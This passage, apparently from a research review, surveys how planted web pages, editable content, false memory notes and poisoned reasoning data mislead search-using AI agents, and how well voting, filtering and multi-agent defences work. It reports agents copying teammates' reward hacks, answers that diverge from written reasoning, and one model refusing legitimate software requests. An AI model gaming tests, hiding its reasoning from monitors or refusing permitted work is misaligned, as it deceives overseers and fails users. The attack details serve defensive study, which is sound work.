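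The experiment by Bi and colleagues also supports this. They kept the false claim and the number of planted pages the same and changed only how the pages presented the claim. It appeared as a bare assertion, as part of an ordinary guide or review, or with a set of ratings, certificates and reports that seemed to confirm it. Agents were worse at recognising the false evidence when the claim appeared better supported. Agents that searched over several rounds were less likely to recommend the fake brand than agents that read a fixed set of pages, but they were no better at recognising bad evidence.

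### Shifts in answers that count as failures

A success rate misses answers that moved towards the attacker's claim without recommending the product. Chen and colleagues had a judge model rate every answer from 0, which matches a sound reference answer, to 1, which matches the attacker's aim. They subtracted the rating for the same question with clean search results. Failed attacks made almost no difference on average, but when the planted sources cited one another, 15.0% of failed attacks still moved the answer by 0.3 or more. An answer that doesn't recommend the herbal capsule but no longer mentions the risk of bleeding would belong in this group.

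Part of the 15.0% is probably ordinary variation between runs, since hidden instructions almost never worked and 2.5% of the failed cases with them still crossed the same threshold. The difference between 15.0% and 2.5% is large, which suggests that success rates understate how much planted pages influence answers.

The models were also poor judges of the damage. For questions about consumer technology, Chen and colleagues asked each model to rate the credibility of its own answers and had an outside judge rate them by the same criteria. When an attack had succeeded, the models rated their answers 0.609 on average and the outside judge rated them 0.297, a gap of 0.312. When an attack had failed, the gap was 0.049. Asking a model to review its own answer therefore seems least useful after a successful attack, when a review matters most. The outside judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was also one of the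 models under test, but a model from another company gave the same verdicts on a sample.

The most robust models resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that some results looked coordinated and answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per case on average and seems to have relied on what it had learned in training. This protects a model well when its training data covered the subject well, but does little for a new product in a data void. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched 4.9 times per case and still had a success rate of 9.1%, so more searching doesn't necessarily make a model safer.

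### Deep research and pages that anyone can edit

In SearchGEO, the planted page always reached the model. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) also measured how often planted content reaches the model. A deep-research agent splits a question into many searches and writes a long report with references. The researchers found that differently worded questions on the same topic often lead to the same few pages, many of which are Reddit threads, videos or other pages where anyone can add text. An attacker can therefore choose where to plant text without knowing which searches the agent will run. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions about comparing products.

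The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. For each topic and system, they chose the editable page the system had retrieved most often. Whenever a search returned that page, their software extended the short summary the agent received with about 13 words praising an invented product or service. They posted nothing on the web.

| System | Planted text reached the agent | Report named the product, once the text had reached the agent | Report named the product, all runs |
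|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the other two multiplied together. When an agent received the planted text, its report named the product 38–51% of the time, but the rate across all runs was 22–37%. With planted text on three pages instead of one, the rate among agents that received it rose to 42–62% and the overall rate to 33–46%. Much of the overall increase came from a higher chance that the search would return at least one of the pages.

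The systems differed mainly in what they did with a page after retrieving it. Co-STORM put every search summary into its notes, so it cited the planted page every time. OmniThink compared passages with the section it was writing and kept only the three most similar, which removed some of the planted text. In another test, agents received whole Reddit threads with a longer planted passage at the end. The passage made up less than 4% of the text they retrieved, but when it reached the agent, reports still named the product in 30–53% of cases.

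A system can cite a planted page without naming the product it promotes. In a test on one topic with only eight words of planted text, Co-STORM cited the page every time but named the product in just 15% of reports. Results also varied by subject. An invented roadside-assistance firm appeared in 45–100% of the reports it could have reached, depending on the system, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0–30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are less likely to accept claims about unknown currencies, but they didn't test this.

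A later test used 460 questions about medical supplements. The planted text reached the agent for 21.5% of them, and 10% of all reports named a compound that doesn't exist. This rate was lower than in the earlier test mostly because the agent retrieved the planted text less often, as the questions were more varied and led to the same page less often.

All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model might reject more of the planted claims. Commercial agents are harder to assess because outsiders can't alter what those agents retrieve without publishing false text. On the same 176 questions, sites with user-written content supplied 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's product. Gemini therefore draws on pages that a stranger could change, but these figures don't measure how often a planted claim would appear in its reports.

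### One page in a data void

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models on the live web. They invented 56 harmless claims on subjects with hardly any reliable coverage, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and published one page for each claim. Twenty-five days later they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in three tones (neutral, excited and sceptical), which gave 504 answers.

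Content from the planted page, or at least a link to it, appeared in 31% of the answers. Where the page was published made the largest difference. The rate was 56% for pages on an established site more than six years old and 29% for pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google by hand. Pages on new sites left for search engines to discover never appeared. Old sites are harder to obtain than new ones, which makes the method more expensive to repeat on a large scale.

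The type of claim also mattered. False details about a recent event were the most likely to succeed, and conspiracy theories the least. One possible reason is that search engines favour recent pages and models treat loaded questions more cautiously, but the experiment didn't test this.

Users had much less influence. The researchers found no significant difference between the three models or the three tones, and ruled out effects large enough to double or halve the odds. When questions used more of the planted page's vocabulary, the success rate rose from 29–32% to 38–39%. This is a realistic problem because people who have heard a claim tend to search for it in the words they heard.

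Of the 149 answers that used or cited the planted content, only 26.8% contained a warning or expressed doubt. The share was 41% for sceptical questions and 16% for neutral ones. Even so, more than half of the sceptical users who received the false content would have seen no sign that it came from a single unconfirmed page.

Every question in the experiment contained the key terms of the claim. A user who asks about "heart balm actions", one of the obsolete terms used, has already heard of them. The results therefore don't measure how often a planted page would reach people who ask about a subject in general terms.

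### Why the rates can't be ranked

These experiments produced rates of about 90%, up to 31.4%, 38–51% and 31%. They do not show that deep-research agents are more vulnerable than ordinary search assistants, or that data voids are no worse than other subjects.

| Experiment | Did the planted text reach the model? | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, fixed database | Usually, with five texts written for each question | The model gave the attacker's answer | About 90% |
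| Recommendations, saved search results | Yes, by design | The answer recommended the product | 0.0–31.4% |
| Deep-research reports | Only cases where it did are counted | The report named the product | 38–51% |
| Data voids, live web | Only sometimes | Content or a link appeared, even with a warning | 31% |

The rate in the data-void experiment depends heavily on how its 504 answers are counted. Leaving out the pages that search engines had to discover by themselves raises the rate from 31% to 42%. Counting only answers that used the planted content without a warning lowers it to 22%.

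The planted pages also faced different amounts of competition. At least seven of the ten results in SearchGEO were real pages about established products, while a data void had almost no other pages. The models tested were released between 2023 (GPT-4 and Llama 2) and 2026. None of the experiments measured how often ordinary users come across planted pages, which depends on how many real campaigns there are and how well they work.

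### Answering from each passage separately

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by when they act. Some change what the search returns or how it ranks the results, and others change how the model uses the results. Other tools trace a bad answer back to the document behind it, which helps someone remove the document after the user has read the answer.

A model normally reads all the retrieved passages together, so one planted passage can affect how it uses the rest. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) prevent this by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers, in the simplest version by giving each passage one vote.

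Suppose a search returns ten passages, of which eight are honest and two are planted. The honest ones split 6–2 in favour of the correct answer. The planted passages can add at most two votes to the other side, so the correct answer still wins 6–4. If a is the number of honest votes for the leading answer, b the number for the runner-up, and k the number of planted passages, the result is safe as long as

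a − b > k

Here the margin is 4, which is larger than 2. With the same honest votes, three planted passages would still lose 6–5, and four could force a tie. The rule holds whatever the planted passages contain, because each passage gets only one vote. Most other defences have only been shown to stop attacks already tried.

Free-form answers are harder to count, since "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. Xiang and colleagues therefore also count keywords across the separate answers, or combine the model's probabilities for each next word. With ten passages, one of them planted, they could guarantee a correct answer to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of questions with short free-form answers. In tests with known attacks, their method cut the attacks' success rates from over 90% to around 10%. The models were small or old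 by current standards, but the argument about votes doesn't depend on the model.

The method took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval. It had little effect on the accuracy of short answers in most tests, but one model's score for writing short biographies fell from 78 out of 100 to between 63 and 71. The basic version also struggles when the model has to combine several passages to get the whole answer. The method no longer gave any guarantee when half of the ten passages were planted.

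A more basic weakness is that the vote counts passages rather than independent sources. If a search for the herbal capsule returns the company's page and two blog posts based on it, the false claim wins 3–0. The 6–2 example works because most of the retrieved passages come from people with no connection to the attacker, which is often not the case in a data void.

### Looking for evidence that would settle the question

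If the search missed the decisive document, no way of weighing the retrieved ones can recover it. In *Socrates-RAG* (Zhao, Zou and Liu, 2026), the model lists the competing answers, picks a fact that must differ depending on which answer is correct, and searches again for that fact. If it finds nothing decisive after two searches, it is supposed to tell the user that it can't determine the answer.

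An assistant that used this approach for the herbal capsule might look up whether the plant in it affects blood clotting. That search leads to the medical literature, whereas another search for the product's name would probably return more copies of the company's claim.

The researchers tested the method on 48 invented worlds in which several planted pages supported the same false answer and an official record contradicted them. The people and archives were fictional, so the model couldn't know the answers from training. Socrates-RAG answered 45 of the 48 questions correctly. A version that used the same model and the same number of searches, but ordinary search terms, answered 38 correctly. Both solved all 24 cases that required one further document. In the other 24, the first document contained a clue to the second. Socrates-RAG, which was better at putting the clue into its next search,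 solved 21 of these, and the version with ordinary search terms solved 14.

Zhao and colleagues also ran an adapted version of the voting method on the documents from the initial search. It gave the wrong answer in all 48 cases because none of those documents contained the correct one. A filter that removes suspicious documents gave 24 wrong answers and declined to answer in the other 24 cases. The test deliberately kept the decisive evidence out of the initial search, so these results don't mean that either defence is useless. They show that voting can produce a confident false answer when every source it counts is wrong.

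Socrates-RAG produced almost twice as much text as the ordinary searches and took about 60% longer. The test also guaranteed that an official record existed and that a search could find it. On the open web there may be no such record, and then the best the system can do is say that it can't decide.

### Filters that remove good evidence too

Stopping planted pages before the model reads them would be simpler. Sung and colleagues tried a rule that rejects any document containing too many of the question's words, since planted documents often repeat the question to rank highly. To measure the effect on normal searches, they scored the results from 0 to 1, with higher scores when relevant documents appeared near the top.

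One rule rejected a document only if it contained nearly all of the question's words. This removed every planted document that had copied the whole question. In one of the two test collections, the score for clean searches fell only slightly, from 0.465 to 0.440. In the other, it fell by half, from 0.267 to 0.134, because the questions were very short and many good documents also contained all of their words.

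Attackers could also avoid the rule by copying less. When the planted documents contained only four of the question's keywords, at least one still reached the top ten for 78% of questions in the first collection and 22% in the second. A much stricter rule cut these figures to 5.3% and 0.3%, but also lowered the scores for clean searches to 0.082 and 0.065, which would make the search nearly useless. The experiment ended at retrieval, so it didn't measure how many of the surviving documents would have changed an answer.

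Another option is to exclude sites where anyone can post. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such sites for Co-STORM, the average rating of its reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They warn that the rating mostly reflects how well the model writes and may not capture the loss of first-hand accounts. In the herbal capsule case, excluding these sites would also remove the patient's warning.

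Filters that look for unnatural text work even less well. Some early attacks used garbled strings of characters, which a program can detect because they are hard to predict. The planted comments in the deep-research experiment were slightly easier to predict than real ones, so such a filter would tend to discard the real comments and keep the planted ones. Checking the finished report didn't help either, because the rest of the report barely changed.

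A language model could also screen each page before the agent reads it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that screening every page would increase the number of model calls by 33–61%, or by 7–11% if limited to sites with user-written content. They didn't test how many planted comments the screening would catch.

### Warning prompts and false rejection

The simplest defence is to tell the model to be careful. When Chen and colleagues added a few lines telling models to examine sources, compare them and look for signs of manipulation, the attacks' success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. This is a useful improvement, but Gemini 3 Flash was still misled in about a quarter of cases.

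The software around a model can also make it more vulnerable to manipulation. When the researchers ran the same three models inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with nearly default settings, the attacks' overall success rate fell for two models and rose slightly for Gemini 3 Flash. For pages that seemed to come from an institution, Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose by 31.8 percentage points. The researchers didn't identify which part of OpenClaw was responsible. A safety test of a model on its own may therefore be misleading about the safety of a product built on it.

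Bi and colleagues found that instructing agents to be cautious made them look for independent evidence more often, but agents that had already accepted a fake brand rarely dropped it after checking. So a record of extra searches is weak evidence that the final answer is sound.

An overly cautious model can make false rejections, dismissing something legitimate as fake or unsafe. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend OpenClaw skills, add-ons that let the assistant carry out particular tasks. The ten requests involved high-stakes tasks, and the search results contained no planted pages. In 8 of the 10 cases, Claude rejected OpenClaw or the idea of using one of its skills, and it gave no useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4-mini gave a reasonable answer all ten times.

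The models' positions reversed when the planted pages were about an invented skill. Claude refused in all ten cases, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended the skill every time and gave the command to install it. GPT-5.4-mini had one of the best scores in the main experiment, at 0.8%, so its good result for product recommendations didn't carry over to software. In a broader test with three assistant platforms, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of 18 invented skills, the newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude accepted none.

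Counting only successful attacks would give Claude a perfect score in these tests, although its users got no useful help with a real product. Its caution seemed to depend on what was at stake. The researchers changed four of the requests so that the skill would only read information, for example summarising flight prices instead of booking a flight. Claude then stopped rejecting OpenClaw but still gave no useful answer in three of the four cases. It rejected none of the legitimate products in 11 further clean tests, 3 with another assistant and 8 with ordinary developer tools.

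## How pollution spreads through reasoning, memory and groups of agents

In experiments, models that write out their reasoning sometimes catch a false claim before answering and sometimes build on it. Which is more likely seems to depend on how the claim reaches the model and whether the model has already learned the correct answer.

### Documents shaped like reasoning

In *AdversarialCoT*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) added one false document per question to a search database. Each document presented steps to a wrong answer that resembled the target model's own reasoning, and another model revised it after failed attempts. The search returned five documents per question, so most of what the target model read was genuine. Across three sets of 100 questions, the reasoning model Qwen3 still gave the planted answer 71–80% of the time, and GLM4.5 gave it 52–71% of the time.

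The researchers also compared an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model with a related one trained on the reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how often each gave the planted answer.

| Planted document | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| A command to ignore other text | 65% | 32% |
| Ordinary false text | 58% | 51% |
| False reasoning, first draft | 53% | 56% |
| False reasoning, revised | 72% | 74% |

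The reasoning model was much better at resisting commands but only slightly better at resisting false text. First drafts of false reasoning were not clearly more effective overall than ordinary false text, because the search returned them less often. But when the reasoning model did receive a document, it gave the planted answer 76% of the time for first drafts of false reasoning and 52% of the time for ordinary false text. The form of the argument seems to matter, though this result comes from 100 questions and two small models.

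*Persuaded, Not Informed* (2026) reports a related weakness in newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1. In 31 sales cases that involved a contradiction, a pitch from an interested party misled each of seven models at least 87% of the time, and explicit reasoning did not protect them.

### Polluted reasoning in training data

Developers often use public collections of worked problems to teach models to reason. Each problem has a question, a chain of thought and an answer. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) added praise for an invented textbook to the chains of thought of 10 organic chemistry problems in a collection of 1,000. They left the questions and correct answers unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on this collection recommended the book in 79% of its answers about chemistry study materials, a topic that none of the training questions covered.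 It never mentioned the book when asked about other subjects.

The effect also spread to other subjects. When the altered chemistry problems mentioned a commercial privacy service, the model recommended that service in 69% of its answers about online privacy. False ideas were harder to introduce than recommendations, probably because they conflicted with correct information from pretraining. A false rule about chemical structure appeared in 43% of relevant answers, and an exaggerated claim about online anonymity appeared in 22%.

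The altered reasoning named the product or stated the false idea, so the model didn't have to infer either from subtle hints. But all the answers in the dataset were correct, so developers who check only the answers would miss the altered reasoning.

The false chemistry rule appeared less often as the model's reasoning limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, because the model began to correct itself. At 4,096 tokens and above, it reasoned its way back to the error. The textbook recommendation stayed at about 80% at every limit.

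### Corrupted thoughts and correct answers

A similar experiment had a much weaker effect on answers. In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on chains of thought that started on one maths problem, declared it equivalent to a different one and solved that one. The final answers in the training data still addressed the original problem. With the most polluted examples, 63.75% of the model's chains of thought ended on the wrong problem, but only 14% of its answers addressed the wrong problem.

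Open self-correction explains little of this gap. Only 17 of 680 chains contained back-and-forth reasoning about the mismatch. More often, the model followed the false link to the end of its reasoning, then returned to the original problem as soon as it began the answer. The researchers suspect that the special markers separating thought from answer switch the model between two learned ways of continuing the text.

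This gives users some protection, because a corrupted thought often does no damage. But it also means the answer may not come from the written reasoning, and people who monitor a model by reading its chain of thought rely on that connection. A model that can give a good answer after bad reasoning may also write sensible reasoning and then base its answer on something else. Foerster and colleagues cite earlier tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet left problematic hints out of its written reasoning 59% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 81% of the time, even when the hints influenced the model.

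The training may have caused part of the disconnect. Every polluted example paired bad reasoning with a sound answer, which could teach a model to ignore its own reasoning. The training also gave the model correct answers to the problems it was tested on. Chaudhari and colleagues' training data had no questions about textbooks or online privacy, so it had no correct answers to counteract their recommendations. This is probably one reason those recommendations appeared so much more often.

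Other experiments insert errors into a chain of thought and let the model continue. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often still reach the correct answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes models that ignore the error, models that correct it and models that follow it. It also finds that the influence of the written steps depends on how hard the task is.

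In such tests, a model that seems to recover from bad reasoning may simply have copied the final line. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), two small models answered correctly 95% and 98.7% of the time when given corrupted reasoning that still ended with a line stating the correct answer. Corrupting the steps changed accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, while changing the last line changed it by 56 to 94 points.

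### Noticing a contradiction and repeating the claim

A model may point out a flaw and then ignore it in its answer. *CausalT5k* (2026) tested five models on 1,000 questions about cause and effect that contained traps, such as a hidden factor that could explain the result. The models detected the trap in 77–91% of cases. Llama 3.3 70B detected the most traps (91.2%), but in 49.5% of all cases it named the trap and then gave an answer that ignored it.

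The gap also appears inside models. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a simple classifier using a model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether the context was corrupted, but it couldn't predict whether the final answer would be wrong.

In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) told a model to check retrieved documents for contradictions, ignore suspicious information and admit uncertainty when sources disagreed. The share of answers endorsing a planted claim fell from 34% to 24%. In the remaining 24%, the model detected contradictions while reasoning but still repeated the false claim.

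### Separating reading from writing

Yu and colleagues propose that the model that writes the answer should never see the retrieved documents. Their system, Cordon-MAS, divides the work among four components:

- The Extractor reads the documents and reduces them to short factual claims, without the persuasive wording.
- The Auditor compares the claims and rejects risky ones.
- The Gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.
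- The Synthesizer writes the answer from the approved claims alone.

The Auditor gives each claim a risk score

R = I × (1 − S)

where I measures how much the answer would change without the claim, and S is the share of claims on the same subject from other documents that agree with it. The Auditor rejects any claim with a score above 0.65. Suppose the herbal capsule company's page is the only one that calls the capsule safe with blood thinners, and I is 0.9. Then S is 0, the risk is 0.9, and the Auditor rejects the claim. It would also reject a lone patient's warning with the same influence. If the search returns two blog posts that repeat the company's claim and nothing that contradicts it, S rises to 1, the risk falls to 0, and the claim passes.

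Across five sets of about 50 questions, the system endorsed planted claims in 2.1% of cases, compared with 27.5% for ordinary retrieval, a reported reduction of 92.4%. The voting method of Xiang and colleagues endorsed them in 14.3% of cases in the same test.

Cordon-MAS achieved this reduction at 2.8 times the running cost, and it answered only 60% of questions when the documents were clean. Its answers were right more often than those from ordinary retrieval, so it still answered about 49% of all these questions correctly, close to the 53% for ordinary retrieval. The main difference is that it declined to answer many questions that ordinary retrieval got wrong.

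The 92.4% figure also depends on the attack and the sample. When several planted documents supported one another, 63.3% of these attacks got through the whole system. On a different sample of questions from one dataset, the endorsement rate was 26.5% instead of 2.0%. Separation alone doesn't seem to provide most of the protection. In a test of the components, removing the Auditor raised the average rate from 6% to 41%, even though the Synthesizer still received no documents. The system therefore depends heavily on comparing sources, so it has the same weakness as voting.

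### False notes that return

A false claim can also return through the notes an assistant saves between conversations. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied this with documents designed to make an assistant save something untrue about its user, such as a preference for a certain brand. As with planted web pages, the attack must succeed at three stages: the assistant has to save the note, retrieve it later and use it.

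GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of false notes meant to influence conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. For notes meant to influence actions with tools, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% and Claude saved 6.5%. These rates come from text that the researchers had optimised to get the notes saved. With a simpler method, a fake user review, GPT-5.5 saved 4.2% of the conversational notes and Claude saved none.

The researchers then tested the later stages in new conversations. The ranges in the table cover six models.

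| Later task | Note retrieved | Note used, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Related conversation | 90–95% | 42–85% |
| Unrelated conversation | 3–8% | 0–6% |
| Related task with tools | 94–98% | 60–89% |
| Unrelated task with tools | 13–18% | 6–17% |

For GPT-5.5 in a related conversation, the rates for the three stages multiply to about 50% (0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54). The effect almost disappears in unrelated conversations. A false note is therefore more like a wrong belief than a changed value. In the capsule example, the note would affect the answer to a question about an operation but not a request for a recipe.

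Stricter instructions about what to save helped some models a great deal. One set reduced the rate for Kimi-K2.6 from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted their text to the defence.

One false note in an agent's memory can also lead to more. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one instruction in something an agent read, then had the agent carry out a series of ordinary tasks with one of five memory systems. An agent that followed the instruction could save a record of its own action, which then became a second source for the same behaviour. Depending on the memory system, 18–40% of the later retrievals that contained the instruction included such a newly written or rewritten note. Yang and colleagues suggest that several notes may make an instruction look like an established practice.

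Retrieving the instruction changed the agent's behaviour only about a quarter of the time with four of the systems, and about 14% of the time with the fifth. The false note also had less effect when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, because it had to compete with them, and it then influenced at most 5.3% of later tasks. But a note has many chances to take effect over a long series of tasks, and with one system it still influenced at least one later task in 45% of runs.

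*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to save and retrieve more were easier to exploit, so the features that make memory useful also increase the risk.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

When agents work in teams, one agent's output becomes another's input. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, with the design and analysis of each experiment fixed in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test, so correct code could not pass them all. The instructions forbade code written to get around the tests and told agents to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified.

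Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, labeled as accepted or not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but agents also cheated without one. In the first round of a team experiment, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. A follow-up traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, while 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

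Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one. The overall cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

The timing of a warning seems to matter. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did so if the record already showed the cheat as accepted. Rejecting cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated.

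### A changed value or a local norm

There is only weak evidence that agents keep cheating after the example of an accepted cheat is gone, as they should if it had changed what they value. On a second problem with an empty record, agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. But both problems were in the same conversation, so the first was still part of the model's input. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

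The model's weights also stayed the same. It seems more likely that the agents treated the record as evidence of what was allowed, which is closer to a changed belief. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record of the same cheat included a line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance, which supports this explanation.

Permission can't fully explain why the cheating spread, because many agents copied cheats that were labelled as rejected in the record. Agents could also learn from the record how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass, so some of the cheating may have spread because they learned how to cheat rather than that cheating was acceptable.

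An agent's values still affect the result, because it has to weigh an explicit rule against signs that others ignore it. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so the same record doesn't lead every model to cheat. Differences in training may explain this, but which models cheat more could change with the task. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

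A team's local norm could become a model's lasting value if a developer later trained the model on the team's records, with the accepted cheats marked as good work. Earlier research found that cheating learned in training can spread to unrelated tasks, but Vaid's experiments included no training.

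## What has been found on the open web

In a controlled experiment, researchers plant the false text themselves, so they know what it said, when it appeared and which answers it could have affected. Nobody has such a record for the open web. Investigators can find websites that publish falsehoods and chatbots that repeat some of those falsehoods, but they then have to work out whether the websites caused the chatbots' answers.

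The best-documented case is the Pravda (Russian for "truth") network, a large group of websites that mostly translate and republish pro-Kremlin stories from Russian state media and similar sources in many languages. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, investigated it with the Finnish company CheckFirst. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) links the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 and 6.3 million in 2025.

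### Two tests with very different results

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported for NewsGuard that ten leading chatbots repeated a Moscow-based news network's false stories 33% of the time. According to Daly, a reporter for the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, NewsGuard put 15 false stories to each chatbot in three ways, for a total of 450 answers: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the story was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it.

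Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. On 22 April 2025 they asked four chatbots the same 13 questions in eight sessions, four in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The team blamed data voids more than deliberate flooding.

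| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false stories, each asked in three ways | 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on very obscure claims |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the falsehood | 33.5% | 5% |
| Other answers | 48.2% debunked it, 18.2% were inconclusive | 95%, not divided further |

The detailed split for NewsGuard comes from The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

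### How each choice moves the number

How often answers referred to a Pravda site depended heavily on the subject of the question. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims did, compared with 14 of 160 (9%) for NewsGuard's questions and 20 of 160 (13%) for questions about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. A test with only the widely debunked claims would have produced a rate of 0% instead of the overall 8%.

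But the choice of stories probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%. Even if all 21 answers that supported a falsehood had come from NewsGuard's five questions, the rate for those questions would have been 13%.

The measured rate also depends on which chatbots are tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash supported falsehoods in 13.5% of its answers, which works out to 14 of the 21 such answers from all four chatbots. The rate for the other three together was about 2%. NewsGuard's figure is an average over ten chatbots, including some that Alyukov and colleagues didn't test, such as Meta's.

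A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated someone who wanted to produce propaganda. Those prompts test whether a chatbot will help a propagandist, not whether it misleads an ordinary reader. But including them doesn't always raise the rate of false claims. In a later NewsGuard test of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, such prompts drew false claims in 2 of 10 cases for Russian stories and 0 of 10 for Iranian ones, compared with 3 of 20 and 4 of 20 for ordinary prompts.

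The two teams also treated unclear answers differently. If NewsGuard had counted every answer that failed to debunk the story, its rate would have been about 52%. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the false claim. About ten other answers cited Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports". Counting those as failures would raise their rate from 5% to 7% or 8%.

A chatbot that declines to answer repeats no false claims but also fails to debunk them, so refusals can lower or raise its failure rate depending on which of these an audit counts. *AI chatbot disinformation doubles in a year* (Cimpanu, 2025) reports that the rate of false claims in NewsGuard's general audits rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, apparently because chatbots had begun trying to answer more questions. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports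 that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western chatbots, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer.

The 416 answers also provide less evidence than 416 independent answers would, because they come from 52 combinations of question and chatbot, each repeated eight times. Repeated answers disagreed about the false claim only 3–4% of the time for three of the four chatbots, and 17% of the time for Gemini. If one chatbot had failed all eight times on one more question, the rate of bad answers would have risen from 5% to 7%.

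Finally, Alyukov and colleagues ran their test several weeks after NewsGuard's report had drawn attention to the network. By then, a search may have returned more articles debunking the false stories in the report, and developers may have blocked some of the network's sites.

Alyukov and colleagues make two criticisms of NewsGuard. The more serious is that it doesn't publish its full prompts and scoring rules, so outsiders can't check how it classified each answer. The other is that it mixes up repeated claims with claims that chatbots had flagged as false, but this is hard to reconcile with the published split, which lists debunked claims separately. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells AI developers data for blocking false claims. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often ordinary users encounter these stories, since both teams chose questions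 about known falsehoods.

### Data voids and deliberate flooding

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had successfully manipulated the chatbots, its sites would have turned up in answers to all kinds of questions. They turned up only for obscure ones. But successful manipulation should also produce this pattern, because a flood of false articles should have the most effect where there is little accurate text to compete with it.

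The team's better argument is that the network translates pro-Kremlin stories wholesale, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, while a campaign aimed at data voids would presumably concentrate on neglected subjects. That is a reason to doubt that the network carefully chooses which gaps to fill. But a network that publishes millions of articles on all sorts of subjects will fill many gaps without targeting any.

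*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes Russian state media reports from January 2025 that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike on Ukraine. Denmark's defence command said it had no such instructor. There was almost nothing else online about a pilot of that name. Because of this data void, chatbots had no better source than the propaganda, and several repeated the false story as fact.

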